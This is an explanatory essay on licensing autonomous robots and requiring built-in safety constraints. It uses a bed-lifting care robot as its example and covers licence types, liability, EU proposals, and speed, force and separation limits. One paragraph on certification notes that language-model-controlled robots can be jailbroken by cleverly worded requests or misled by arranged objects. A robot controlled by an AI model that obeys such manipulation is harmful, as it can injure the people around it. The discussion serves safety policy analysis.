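# Licensing autonomous robots and requiring built-in safety constraints

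## What robot licences and built-in safety constraints are

A robot licence is an authority's permission, required before someone makes, sells or uses a robot. The authority can attach conditions to the licence and can revoke it. A built-in safety constraint is a hardware or software feature meant to avoid harm by limiting what a robot can do, even if its user or main controller (the program that chooses its movements) commands otherwise. A government can combine the two by forbidding the sale or use of a robot until its maker shows that the constraints are present and work.

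Suppose a company sells a home robot that lifts an elderly woman out of bed each morning and sets her down in a chair. It has two padded arms, cameras, and sensors that measure the load on each arm. Software controls where the arms go and how fast they rise, without a human operator. Arms strong enough to lift her can also injure her, so the maker cannot make the robot safe just by making it weak.

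### Which machines count as autonomous robots

A licensing law has to say which machines it covers. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution asking the European Commission to propose legislation, has an annex with four characteristics for a common legal definition of smart autonomous robots:

- an ability to become autonomous by using sensors or swapping data with the surroundings, and by analysing the results;
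- an ability to learn from what happens to the robot and from its dealings with people and things;
- a physical support of some form, meaning a body;
- an ability to adjust what the robot does to suit its surroundings.

The lifting robot has a body, senses the woman's position, and changes its grip when she shifts her weight. It may or may not learn, depending on whether its maker lets the software adjust to her over the weeks or freezes it before sale. The resolution's annex lists learning as a criterion without qualification, but the main text marks it as optional. Making it optional seems more sensible, since frozen software can move an arm into someone's ribs too. The main text also lists "at least a minor physical support", which excludes a chatbot, and the absence of biological life.

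Engineers use a shorter definition. The International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary, *Robotics* (2021), defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. It defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks from current state and sensing, without human intervention. An assessor can judge the degree of autonomy only for a particular task. The vocabulary classes a remotely operated manipulator as a robotic device, not a robot. So if a worker in a distant office steered the lifting arms by joystick, a law that covered only autonomous machines would not apply, though the woman in the arms would run much the same risk of a fall.

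A robot's class also depends on the purpose its maker states. ISO counts physical support at home among the tasks of a service robot, but it classes a robot intended as medical electrical equipment separately, as a medical robot, so the lifting robot could be either.

### Four things a licence can attach to

"Licensing robots" can mean at least four policies, because an authority can license a robot's design, an individual robot, its operator or its designer.

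A licence can cover a robot's design, much as type approval covers a car model. An authority examines the design once, and the maker may then sell every unit built to it. For a robot that lifts a woman out of bed, the maker would have to show that the arms stay within a safe force, that they do not drop her when the power fails, and that the robot can tell a person from a rolled-up duvet. One examination covers thousands of homes, but the examiner never sees the particular robot in her bedroom, so cannot check the condition of its three-year-old brakes.

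A licence can apply to an **individual robot**, much as a car has a number plate and, in many countries, must pass periodic inspections. *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) contrasts Britain's register of car keepers with the lack of a similar requirement for dog and cat owners. It favours the car model for robots because an injured person needs to find someone who can stop the machine and pay for the damage. It leaves open whether the register should cover every robot or only those whose ownership is not obvious, such as a robot that roams outdoors or works in a school or hospital. Under the narrower rule, the woman's robot would not need to be registered while it stayed in her bedroom, but an identical one in a hospital would. *Why we need a robot registry* (2020), published on Robohub by the trade association Silicon Valley Robotics, also proposes licence plates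 for robots in public spaces.

A register records who owns a robot but does little on its own to make a lift safe. To act as a safety licence, it needs a condition, such as a yearly test of the brakes and load sensors, and an authority that can take a robot out of use when it fails. European machinery law also distinguishes between checking a single machine and checking a design. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work, lists "unit verification" and "type-examination" as separate procedures.

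**An operator licence** is like a driving licence. ISO's 2021 vocabulary describes a robot's operator as the person designated to start, monitor and stop its intended operation. That person is usually easy to identify in a factory, but in the woman's home it might be her daughter, a visiting carer or the woman herself. A licence could require the daughter to take a short course on the robot's weight limit, checking that the floor is clear, and when to press the stop button. If the woman lives alone, the same licence would require her to pass a test before the robot could help her out of bed. This becomes more awkward as robots become more autonomous, because the operator has less to do and the people who gain most from the robot may be the least able to qualify.

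A government could license the people who design robots, just as some places allow only a licensed engineer to sign the plans for a bridge. The Parliament's annex contains a text called a "licence" for designers. The engineers behind the lifting robot would have to show that they know how to analyse a fall hazard, and they could lose the right to practise if they hid a bad test result. This licence would cover only the designer's competence and conduct. A competent engineer can still produce a bad arm, and revoking her licence doesn't fix or remove the robots already in people's homes.

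A government can combine these licences, as most governments do with cars, where the model, the vehicle and the driver each need separate permission. Only the design licence depends directly on whether the product has the constraints. A unit licence can require a check that they still work, and the licences for people concern how someone builds or uses the machine.

### What makes a constraint "built in"

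Suppose the arms can safely carry 100 kilograms. The maker could print that limit on a label, the government could make it an offence to lift anyone heavier, or a court could order the maker to pay damages after an arm gives way. These measures can work only by changing what a person decides to do. A built-in constraint controls the machine directly. When the load sensors read more than 100 kilograms, the arms do not rise, even if the daughter has not read the label and the main controller has commanded a lift.

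Safety engineers rank the options in much this order. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of its general standard on machine design, gives designers three steps to take in sequence:

1. Inherently safe design, which removes a hazard or reduces its risk through the design or operating characteristics of the machine, without guards or protective devices.
2. Safeguarding, which adds guards and protective devices against the hazards that remain.
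3. Information for use, such as warnings, instructions and advice on training, which covers the risk left after the first two steps.

The steps come in this order because features inherent in the machine are likely to keep working, while experience shows that even well-designed safeguards can fail or people can defeat them, and users may not follow instructions. The draft therefore bars designers from using information as a substitute for the first two steps.

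Built-in constraints come from both of those first two steps. Rounded, padded arms are more reliable than the 100-kilogram cut-off, which depends on a sensor, wiring and code, any of which can fail. But the designer of a lifting robot can't rely on inherent measures like padding as much as she would like, because a standard one is to keep the moving part's force too low to hurt anyone, and lifting takes substantial force.

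Then there is the matter of who can switch the constraint off. If the daughter can disable the weight limit from a menu, the limit is only a default setting. Complete protection against tampering is probably too much to ask of a product that sits in someone's house for ten years with a screwdriver in the next room. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), its law on machinery, settles for less: guards and protective devices must not be easy to bypass. (The Regulation leaves out certain household appliances, so it may not cover this robot at all, but its general rules show what a legislator can ask for.)

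The stop button is a mixed case. The Regulation requires most machines to have an emergency stop that is available in every operating mode, so in that sense it overrides the main controller. But it does nothing until somebody presses it, and the Regulation treats it as a backup to other safeguards, not a replacement for them.

A lifting robot also shows why requiring an off-switch is not enough. Designers call the condition that a machine must reach when something goes wrong its safe state. For a floor-cleaning robot, standing still without power is usually safe, but if the lifting robot's arms went limp when it lost power, the woman would fall. The Regulation requires an emergency stop to halt the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks", and nothing the machine is holding may fall when the power supply fails. This robot therefore probably needs brakes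 that grip when the current stops, and perhaps a way to lower the woman by hand, because she would not be safe for long in mid-air either. The examiner of the design has to ask about the whole sequence from the fault until she is safely in a chair.

### Control before harm and control after it

Prior approval and liability are both meant to reduce injuries. Prior approval requires the maker of the lifting robot to satisfy an authority before the first sale. Under liability, the maker can sell the robot at once but must pay damages if it drops someone and the law holds the maker responsible.

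Self-certification falls between licensing and liability. The maker declares that the product meets legal requirements, which apply from the first unit, but no authority or other outside body has to check the evidence before sale. In Europe, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements is called conformity assessment. Either the maker or an independent body carries it out, depending on the product.

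Liability does not require officials to predict how a new machine will fail, and it does not delay a good robot while its maker waits for approval. It also gives makers a reason to prevent accidents, because they expect to pay for injuries. That incentive weakens if the maker is too small to pay or if victims cannot prove their case. The product liability directive of the time required an injured person to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The European Parliament doubted that this would work for robots that learn from experience and behave unpredictably. It wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" that records their operations and the logic behind their decisions. It also suggested compulsory insurance, as for cars, with a fund for victims whom no policy covers.

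Insurance would pay for the woman's hospital bed, but at her age a broken hip may end her independent life, and no payment reverses that. This is the main argument for checking the arms first. It is strongest where the injury is grave and the examiner can test for the failure in advance, as with a brake that slips under load. It applies much less well to a rare error by the vision software in a bedroom unlike any the maker tried. For such errors, a government will probably want liability as well as approval.

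The benefit of a licence may come later than the licence itself. Boden and colleagues suggested a register that would take effect before a robot is used, but it would mainly help after an accident, by giving the injured person a name with which to start their inquiries.

### Who answers for the robot

The popular picture of a built-in constraint comes from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose three laws apply to the robot itself. A robot must not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must also protect itself, unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two laws.

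A British group rejected that arrangement. In September 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder of research, and its sister council for the arts and humanities brought together people from technology, industry, law, the arts and social science. The five principles that came out of the meeting went online in 2011, and Boden and colleagues later published them in a journal. In short form:

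1. Nobody should design a robot whose only or main purpose is to kill or injure people, unless national security calls for it.
2. "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents", and people should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law.
3. Robots are products, and their designers should use processes that assure safety and security.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts, and makers should not use an illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable users.
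5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The group behind the EPSRC principles of robotics thought Asimov's laws do not work in practice, but its main complaint was that they address robots as if they were people, when the real subjects of any law are the humans who design and use robots. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, explained that the group meant its first three principles to correct Asimov's three laws. For example, Asimov's third law has a robot protect itself, while the group's third principle protects people from badly made robots. On Bryson's account, a manufacturer should answer for a robot exactly as the maker of a car or a power tool answers for its product.

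None of this counts against built-in constraints, but it means that the laws requiring them should apply to companies rather than robots. A court cannot enforce "The robot shall not drop her" against a machine. If the rule is instead "No company shall sell a lifting robot whose arms release their load when the power fails," an inspector can test the arms to see whether the company has complied.

Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, raised a problem that the second principle leaves unresolved. If humans are responsible and robots are not, then using a robot replaces a responsible agent with a machine, and someone has to work out the consequences. A human carer lifting the woman would notice her wince and be responsible for any decision to carry on. If a robot does the lifting, the maker has to foresee the wince, the daughter has to keep the machine in repair, and whoever starts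 the lift has to be ready to stop it. The carer's duty is now divided among three parties, who might each assume that another was responsible for dealing with the wince.

Bryson thought existing law should be adequate for robots sold as ordinary products, although she noted with approval that some countries had begun requiring licences for drones. Boden and colleagues wanted the robotics industry to adopt or develop public standards and tests, so that the public could be sure every safeguard was in place before a robot reached the market. They cited household appliances and children's toys as precedents, though some robots may do things these products usually don't, such as lifting a person out of bed.

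## The legal instruments, and the proposals made for robots

A government that thinks appliance law is too weak for a robot that lifts people can choose from about six legal instruments. From strongest to weakest, they are the individual licence, type approval, self-certification, registration, compulsory insurance and liability. The ranking reflects how much someone other than the maker has to approve before the robot lifts anyone. It is rough, because a strict insurer can be harder to satisfy than a lax inspector.

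### Six instruments, from licence to lawsuit

With an individual licence, an authority decides case by case whether to permit a use before it begins. The case could be the lifting robot in the woman's bedroom or a care home's plan to use forty of them. The authority can make a constraint, such as the 100-kilogram cut-off, a condition of the licence, and can withdraw the licence if an inspector finds that someone has disabled the constraint. No other instrument gives as much control over the particular machine, but this control is expensive. If an inspector can visit 200 homes a year, a country with 100,000 lifting robots needs 500 inspectors to see each robot once a year.

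Type approval is much cheaper because one examination before the first sale covers every unit. The authority can refuse any design that lacks the constraint, so every household robot sold has it without home inspections.

Under self-certification, the maker tests a robot's brake against a published requirement and decides whether it passes before the first sale. An authority usually gets involved only later, when it takes a robot from the market to test or asks to see the maker's file. The requirement can be identical to the one used in type approval. American car makers certify their own models against federal safety standards, while European authorities approve models before sale, and both systems require working brakes. The difference matters most when a maker is careless or dishonest, because robots that fail the requirement can stay in people's homes until somebody notices.

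With registration, the owner or maker enters the robot on an authority's list, usually before use. Registration doesn't by itself require any safety constraint, but if a batch of brakes turns out to be faulty, the authority can write to every household with an affected robot. A government could also tell the registrar to refuse to register any robot without an approved design, but it would then be using the register to enforce a licence.

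Under compulsory insurance, the law forbids anyone to sell or use the robot without cover, and a private insurer decides what terms to offer. An insurer that expects to pay for injuries such as broken hips has a reason to ask about a lifting robot's brakes. It could charge less for a robot with two independent brakes, or refuse to cover one with none. But insurers prefer to set prices from past claims, and there are none for a new kind of robot. The insurer may therefore charge every maker the same, with no discount for better brakes. Or it may refuse to cover lifting robots at all, which would mean that a private company had in effect banned them.

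Courts impose liability after someone is hurt. They usually can't order makers to fit a brake in advance. But if a court awards damages to an injured person because a reasonable maker would have fitted a brake, every other maker has a strong reason to fit one, which protects later users.

### When prior approval works better than liability

The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) set out the standard analysis of this choice. It starts by assuming that a company compares the cost of a precaution with the damages it expects to pay. Suppose a better brake costs €200 per robot and prevents an average of €500 of injuries over the robot's life. A maker that expects to pay for every injury will fit the brake without any official telling it to, because doing so saves €300. Shavell then asked when this reasoning fails.

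The choice between liability and regulation depends partly on who knows more. The maker usually knows its own motors and costs better than an official does, which favours liability, because liability leaves the choice of precaution to the maker. But an authority may have accident reports from twenty companies, or medical research on how little force breaks an elderly person's hip, which a small maker might never collect for itself. The case for regulation grows stronger as the authority's advantage in knowledge increases.

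Liability also deters a maker less when the damages could exceed what it can pay. Suppose a start-up with €2 million is about to send out a software update that has a one in ten chance of making its robot arms release their loads in fifty homes on the same morning, causing €10 million of injuries. A test that would catch the fault costs €500,000. The test is worth running, because the expected harm is €1 million. But the company can't lose more than its €2 million, so its own expected loss is only €200,000, and it saves money by skipping the test. Raising the damages doesn't help, because the company already couldn't pay them in full.

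The maker may also never be sued, because victims may not know what hurt them, the harm may appear years later, or they may be unable to prove who caused it. If only one victim in three wins compensation, the maker expects to pay about €167 for each robot without the €200 brake, so it leaves the brake out. The European Parliament saw the same problem in robots that learn.

Shavell also considered running costs. These tend to favour liability, because courts act only after an injury, while an authority has to examine careful and careless makers alike. He concluded that neither approach was always best, and that using both together often made sense.

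The case for requiring prior approval of the lifting robot depends heavily on who makes the robot. A large medical company with good records and a reputation to lose already has most of the right incentives, but a start-up with one product and little money does not. Compulsory insurance helps cover damages the start-up couldn't pay, and a black box that records the lift makes it easier for a victim to prove what happened. Both make liability work better, but neither ensures that the robot's arm has a brake before someone falls.

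### Three ways to write the same rule

Having chosen an instrument, a government still has to decide what the rule should say. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), distinguished rules that prescribe a technology or design, rules that prescribe a result, and rules that prescribe how a company must plan. A ban on dropping people when the power fails could take any of these forms:

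- **Design rule:** "Each lifting arm shall have two spring-loaded brakes that close when the current stops."
- **Performance rule:** "If the power fails at any point in a lift, arms carrying 100 kilograms shall not sink by more than two centimetres."
- **Management-based rule:** "The maker shall identify every way in which the arms could drop a person, adopt and test a measure against each, keep records for the authority, and revise the plan after any fall."

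An inspector can enforce the design rule with a screwdriver and a torch. But if someone invents a gearbox that can't run backwards, the arms will stay up without a brake, and the rule will forbid this better machine. The rule also allows a maker to fit two weak brakes, unless it specifies the springs too.

The performance rule would allow the gearbox, but it needs a good test, and a maker can design the robot to pass that test. Arms that hold a rigid 100-kilogram weight may behave differently when they hold a frightened woman who grabs at the bedside table.

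The management-based rule uses the maker's knowledge and covers dangers that no official has thought of. Its weakness is that a company can produce excellent documentation for an unsafe robot. The authority therefore needs staff who can judge whether a hazard analysis is serious, and they may be harder to hire than inspectors who only check that a required part, such as a brake, is present.

Coglianese and Lazer's advice is roughly to regulate results where an authority can measure them, to prescribe a technology where companies are similar enough for one solution to suit them all, and to consider management-based rules where neither condition holds. A falling arm is easy to measure, so a performance rule seems right for the power failure. A management-based rule may be the only practical one for a vision system that mistakes the woman's arm for a fold in the blanket once in a million lifts,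 because no affordable test would reliably show an error that rare and makers use very different software. A licence for the whole robot would probably need both kinds of rule.

### What the European Parliament proposed

The European Parliament's resolution of February 2017 drew on most of these instruments. The Parliament asked for a Union-wide register of advanced robots, limited to specific categories and only where necessary. It also assumed some form of approval before sale, since it wanted robots to be tested, certified and approved for the market in a single member state, whose decision the others would accept. That would spare the maker of the lifting robot 27 separate examinations, but it would also let a lenient authority in one country decide for the rest. The Parliament therefore wanted effective surveillance of robots already on the market.

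Its ideas on liability were more unusual. One option was to limit the liability of a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who paid into a compensation fund. Anyone dealing with the robot could use its registration number to look up who had contributed to the fund and the limits of the fund's liability for property damage. Another option, for the long run, was to give the most sophisticated robots legal status as "electronic persons" that would have to make good the damage they caused.

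The annex's "Licence for Designers" tells designers to "integrate obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)", as far as these are consistent with reasonable design objectives. They should also ensure that a robot's "decision-making steps are amenable to reconstruction and traceability". Before testing a robot in a real environment, or involving people in its design and development, they should obtain "a positive opinion from a Research Ethics Committee".

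The kill-switch clause is a loose design rule because it requires a switch but does not specify a safe state. Under another clause, which partly fills this gap, engineers should not deploy a robot without safeguarding the "safety, efficacy and reversibility" of its operation. The traceability clause prescribes a result and leaves the method to the designer. For the lifting robot, an investigator would need to be able to work out after a fall whether the software had misread a load sensor or had read it correctly and lifted anyway.

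The ethics clause is the closest to a licence, because the designer needs somebody else's agreement before going ahead. Under a separate code in the annex, a committee should consider withdrawing its approval from a study it judges unethical. But the clause applies to testing and development, so a company that had finished its trials would not need the committee's opinion to sell the robot.

The "Licence for Users" gives users both rights and duties. Users may expect a robot to perform the tasks its maker explicitly designed it to do. They should respect other people's privacy, including by switching off video monitors during intimate procedures, so the daughter should switch off the monitor when the robot helps her mother wash. They may not modify a robot to work as a weapon. The daughter doesn't have to pass a test or apply to anyone for the licence.

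Neither text is a licence in the ordinary sense, because no authority grants it or can take it away. The engineers' code in the same annex is voluntary by its own terms. A legal commentary from JD Supra treated the whole charter, including both licences, as "a soft law instrument", which could be binding to varying degrees. The Parliament wanted the Commission to consider the charter's principles when proposing laws, so a kill-switch duty could have become binding later if the Commission had put one in a bill.

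Published vote counts for the resolution differ. The European Parliament's online summary gives 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), the Polish edition of that day's minutes, gives 396 votes in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions. Agence Europe's news report *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* has the same totals as the minutes. The minutes show that the summary's figures come from a separate vote on whether to keep the word "strictly" in a passage saying that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does. An attempt to delete the passage on electronic persons failed by 285 votes to 313.

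The resolution could not create any of these instruments by itself. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) explained that the Commission did not have to follow the recommendations but had to give reasons if it refused. One reply to the European Parliament's request for a liability law was that European legislation on robots already existed, including the Machinery Directive and the General Product Safety Directive. According to the National Law Review, the Commission responded on 16 May 2017 with a paper announcing initiatives on product liability and product safety rules, certification and insurance schemes for autonomous cars, and research funding. Apart from the schemes for cars, the Commission chose to work through general product law. The National Law Review's list of measures did not include the licences for designers and users.

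### Certification proposals, and a commission to advise on robots

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the American lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. Companies would have a reason to seek certification because it would limit their liability. If the lifting robot were certified, a woman it injured would have to prove that the maker or seller had been negligent. If it were uncertified, they would be strictly liable, meaning that they would owe damages even if they had taken every reasonable care. They would also be jointly and severally liable, so she could collect the whole sum from any one of them.

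Scherer's scheme avoids an outright ban on new machines, but it depends on the threat of damages, and Shavell's start-up with €2 million has less to fear from that than a large company does. The makers most in need of an examination might therefore be the most willing to skip it. Joint liability partly solves this problem, because a big retailer that could end up paying for the start-up's mistakes would probably refuse to stock an uncertified robot. The European Parliament's compensation fund also offered lighter liability, but in exchange for money. Under Scherer's scheme, the maker has to produce evidence of safety, which makes it the better tool for getting a constraint built in.

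Ryan Calo, a law professor, was more concerned with what officials knew. In *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), written for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, he observed that American agencies were dealing with robots separately, one with drones and another with driverless cars. His commission would gather technical experts to advise those agencies, lawmakers and courts. Because it would not write rules for robots, at least at first, it could not require a brake itself, but it could help a transport or consumer agency understand which brake to require. The European Parliament wanted a similar agency, staffed by regulators and outside technical and ethical experts, to monitor robots and recommend regulation. Both proposals address Shavell's point about knowledge, since officials who don't understand a robot can hardly improve on its maker's judgement.

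Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) make the most recent and most demanding of these proposals. In *Embodied AI*, they recommend mandatory testing and certification for AI systems that have a body and learn through perception and action. After reviewing policy in the United States, the European Union and Britain, they judge the existing rules for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles insufficient. They also want clearer liability, more safety research, and industry-led standards to provide some clarity until laws and international agreements, which take longer, are in place.

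Perlo and colleagues' account of the risks shows why such a certificate would be hard to write. Recent research has shown that users can "jailbreak" robots controlled by language models, as they can the models themselves, by using a cleverly worded request to get around the safety rules. An attacker might also arrange objects in front of the camera so that the robot produces a dangerous action. A robot trained in simulation may behave differently in a real room. If it keeps learning after sale, the version in use will differ from the one the examiner tested. Perlo and colleagues say that high autonomy and continuous learning challenge existing methods of safety testing. Mandatory certification therefore seems most useful for constraints that the learning software can't change, such as the lifting robot's brakes. It offers much weaker assurance about how that software will behave.

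### Objections to licensing

Approval costs roughly the same whether a company sells many robots or few. If a test programme costs €1 million, a maker that sells 100,000 robots pays €10 per robot, while one that sells 500 pays €2,000. Licensing can therefore keep new companies out and protect established ones. The European Parliament proposed a single approval for the whole Union, which would spread the cost over more sales, and its resolution also called for help for small firms and start-ups. Exempting small makers entirely would be a worse solution, because it would remove the check on the companies least able to pay for the injuries they cause, where liability works worst.

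A related worry is capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery, because the authority needs engineers who understand lifting arms and the existing makers employ most of them. The resulting standard may then require the brake those makers already use. A performance rule makes capture harder, because a newcomer can meet it with a different device. Publishing the test results also helps, as does leaving liability in place for approved robots, since a court can then find an approved brake inadequate. Scherer's plan weakens this protection by making certified companies harder to sue.

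Another concern is how quickly the technology changes. In the debate the day before the 2017 vote (European Parliament, 2017), Michał Boni, speaking for the committee on civil liberties, said "this is not the time for strong regulation". He preferred voluntary principles and adjustments to existing law, though he also wanted harmonised standards and a way to register and monitor all artificial intelligence. His caution was reasonable for detailed technical rules, since a 2017 statute that specified a robot's vision software would be outdated now. It applies much less to a rule that a robot's arms must not drop people when the power fails, which should still make sense in thirty years. A legislature can put the lasting requirement in the statute and leave the test method to a standard that engineers revise more often.

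The hardest objection is probably that nobody can say exactly which machines need the licence. Perlo and colleagues concede that "embodied AI" is partly a marketing term. A floor-cleaning robot with a camera could meet the main parts of the Parliament's definition, because it has a body, senses its surroundings and adapts to them, but it can do little harm. A powerful industrial arm that repeats one fixed movement could kill someone, yet it might fall outside the definition. It would be more sensible to set the boundary by hazard, based on how much force the machine can apply, whether people are within reach, and what happens if it stops. This wouldn't settle every case, but it would at least require a licence for the industrial arm and exempt the floor cleaner.

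Overlapping laws make the boundary harder to manage. Perlo and colleagues say that the European Union's AI Act and its machinery rules already create confusing, overlapping requirements for robots. A separate robot licence could add to the confusion unless the legislature specified which existing examinations the licence replaced.

Robot makers have similar complaints. *Industrial Humanoid Policy*, published by the humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics, warns against "arbitrary regulations that stifle creativity". It also accepts that companies must take seriously their "immense responsibility" to the people their technology could affect, and it offers six recommendations for regulating humanoids. Agility's commercial interest could lead it to favor either looser or stricter rules, because a strict rule would raise its costs but might raise a smaller rival's costs by more.

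## Limits on speed, force and distance

Engineers already know how to limit a robot's speed, how hard it touches people and how close it comes to them. An inspector can check these limits with a tape measure and a force gauge, without understanding the software that controls the robot. The methods come from factories, where robot arms that once worked behind fences may now work beside people.

A3's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, a guide from an American trade association for automation, lists four of them:

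- **Safety-rated monitored stop:** the arm stands still while a person is in the shared space, and a safety system checks that it stays still.
- **Hand-guiding:** the person moves the arm by hand.
- **Speed and separation monitoring:** sensors track how far away people are, and the robot slows or stops before it can reach them.
- **Power and force limiting:** the moving robot may touch a person, but only gently enough not to injure them.

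Contact with a moving robot is acceptable only when the robot's power and force are limited. A robot that lifts a woman out of bed has to touch her while it moves, so it can't keep a minimum distance from her during the lift. But when it crosses the bedroom with empty arms, it could keep a minimum distance from her daughter.

### How much distance a robot needs

A robot can't stop instantly, and a person walking towards it keeps walking while it brakes. The distance it has to keep is therefore a sum:

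**required distance = person's travel until the robot has stopped + robot's travel before its brakes act + robot's travel while braking + allowances**

The allowances cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot, and the distance a hand can reach into the sensors' field before the sensors detect it.

Suppose a worker walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second, the walking speed designers are to assume under ISO 13855, the standard on where to place safeguards. The robot approaches at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at a steady rate for 0.3 seconds. With allowances of 0.2 metres, it needs a separation of about 1.1 metres to stop before reaching the worker. If the robot approaches at 2 metres per second, the same brakes take 0.6 seconds and the separation needed is about 2.1 metres.

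| | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 m |
| Robot's travel before braking | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 2 × 0.1 = 0.20 m |
| Robot's travel while braking | ½ × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15 m | ½ × 2 × 0.6 = 0.60 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| **Total** | **1.09 m** | **2.12 m** |

The ½ is there because a robot that brakes steadily averages half its starting speed. Doubling the robot's speed quadruples its braking distance, but the distance the person walks is still the largest item in both columns.

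The required distance therefore depends heavily on how fast the designer assumes people move. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) applies the formula to a small arm moving at 0.3 metres per second. Because the workspace is small, it assumes that a person approaches at no more than 0.8 metres per second, which gives about 0.35 metres if the arm brakes steadily. At 1.6 metres per second, the same arm would need about 0.53 metres. An examiner who checked only the arithmetic might approve a distance that is 18 centimetres too short if people approach at the higher speed.

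The inputs can also change after approval. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) starts with a robot that needs to be about 1.9 metres from a worker, then adds 60 milliseconds to its reaction time, weakens its braking and allows another 10 centimetres for sensor error. The required distance rises to about 2.86 metres, mostly because of the weaker braking, so a robot 2 metres away goes from just far enough to 86 centimetres too close. Heat, heavy loads, wear and dirty sensors can all cause such changes, so an authority should ask for the distance a robot needs with worn brakes as well as new ones.

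A common way to apply the rule is to have a laser scanner monitor two zones around the robot. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which the robot runs at full speed when nobody is in the outer zone, slows steadily as a person comes closer, and stops when the person enters the inner zone. If the inner zone ended at 1 metre and the outer zone at 3 metres, the robot would run at half speed when a person was 2 metres away.

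Fixed zones have to be large enough for the robot's fastest movement, so they often stop it when it could safely continue. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) replaces them with an invisible sphere around each part of the arm, which grows as the arm speeds up. The system recalculates the spheres every tenth of a second. On the platform tested, it raised total production time by 11% compared with never stopping for people. That seems a modest delay in return for safety, but it is enough to give factory managers a reason to shrink the spheres.

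The main controller can also plan its movements around the rule. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) has the controller predict how close a person would come if the robot braked now, and keep that distance above a minimum. The prediction assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant while the robot brakes. In practice, a person's acceleration can change during that time, so the minimum has to include a margin for the error.

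Whichever method the maker chooses, an inspector can test the result without seeing the code. In COVR's test protocol *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021), the tester measures the gap that remains after the robot stops completely.

A robot's distance from people is harder to monitor in a home than in a factory. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) describes external observer systems, built into the robot's workcell, that do this monitoring. In a woman's bedroom with no scanners on the walls, a robot that lifts her would have to carry its own, and they could not see her daughter behind an open wardrobe door.

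### How hard a robot may touch someone

The danger of contact with a robot depends on whether the person can move away. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, distinguishes contact that can clamp a body part from contact where the person can recoil, according to the definitions Certifico reproduces. The daughter can step back if the robot's arm bumps her shoulder in the middle of the room, but if the arm traps her hand against the bed frame, it may keep pressing.

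A force limit alone isn't enough, because the same force hurts more over a smaller area. A push of 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram bag, is mild when a flat pad spreads it over 20 square centimetres. The pressure is forty times higher when the same push comes through a protruding bolt with an area of half a square centimetre. Designers therefore limit pressure as well as force, and round off protruding parts.

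A designer can turn a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body as a spring. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) lists the quantities needed: the greatest acceptable force *F* on that part of the body, its stiffness *k*, and the effective masses of the robot and the body part. The two masses combine into a single mass *m*, where 1/*m* = 1/*m*(robot) + 1/*m*(body). The energy of the collision, ½*mv*², must not exceed the energy the spring absorbs when the force reaches its limit, *F*²/2*k*. The highest acceptable speed is therefore:

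***v* = *F* / √(*m* × *k*)**

In an invented example, the force limit is 150 newtons, the stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre, the arm's effective mass is 10 kilograms and the body part's is 40 kilograms. The reduced mass of the two is 8 kilograms, and the arm may move at up to about 0.34 metres per second. With an effective mass of 30 kilograms, the arm could move at only about 0.23 metres per second.

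The calculation suits accidental bumps, but the lifting robot presses on the woman deliberately, hard enough to carry her, throughout the lift. A speed cap would soften the first touch but would not show whether the arms were holding a frail ribcage safely. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), written for a study group at the engineering institute IEEE, mentions helping an elderly person out of bed as a future job for humanoids and puts it "beyond the collaborative standard".

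### Which standards contain these limits

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, last updated in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 the finished installation. The American National Standards Institute's summary, *ISO 10218-1:2025*, lists the main changes to Part 1. Part 1 now divides robots into two classes with different safety requirements for their control systems, and it includes a test for the maximum force of Class I robots. It also covers cybersecurity where that affects safety, and it incorporates the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 for robots that work alongside people. That specification, ISO (2016), was still available in June 2026, with a replacement in preparation.

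The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). A legislature that leaves the technical detail to a standard may not get the faster updates it hopes for.

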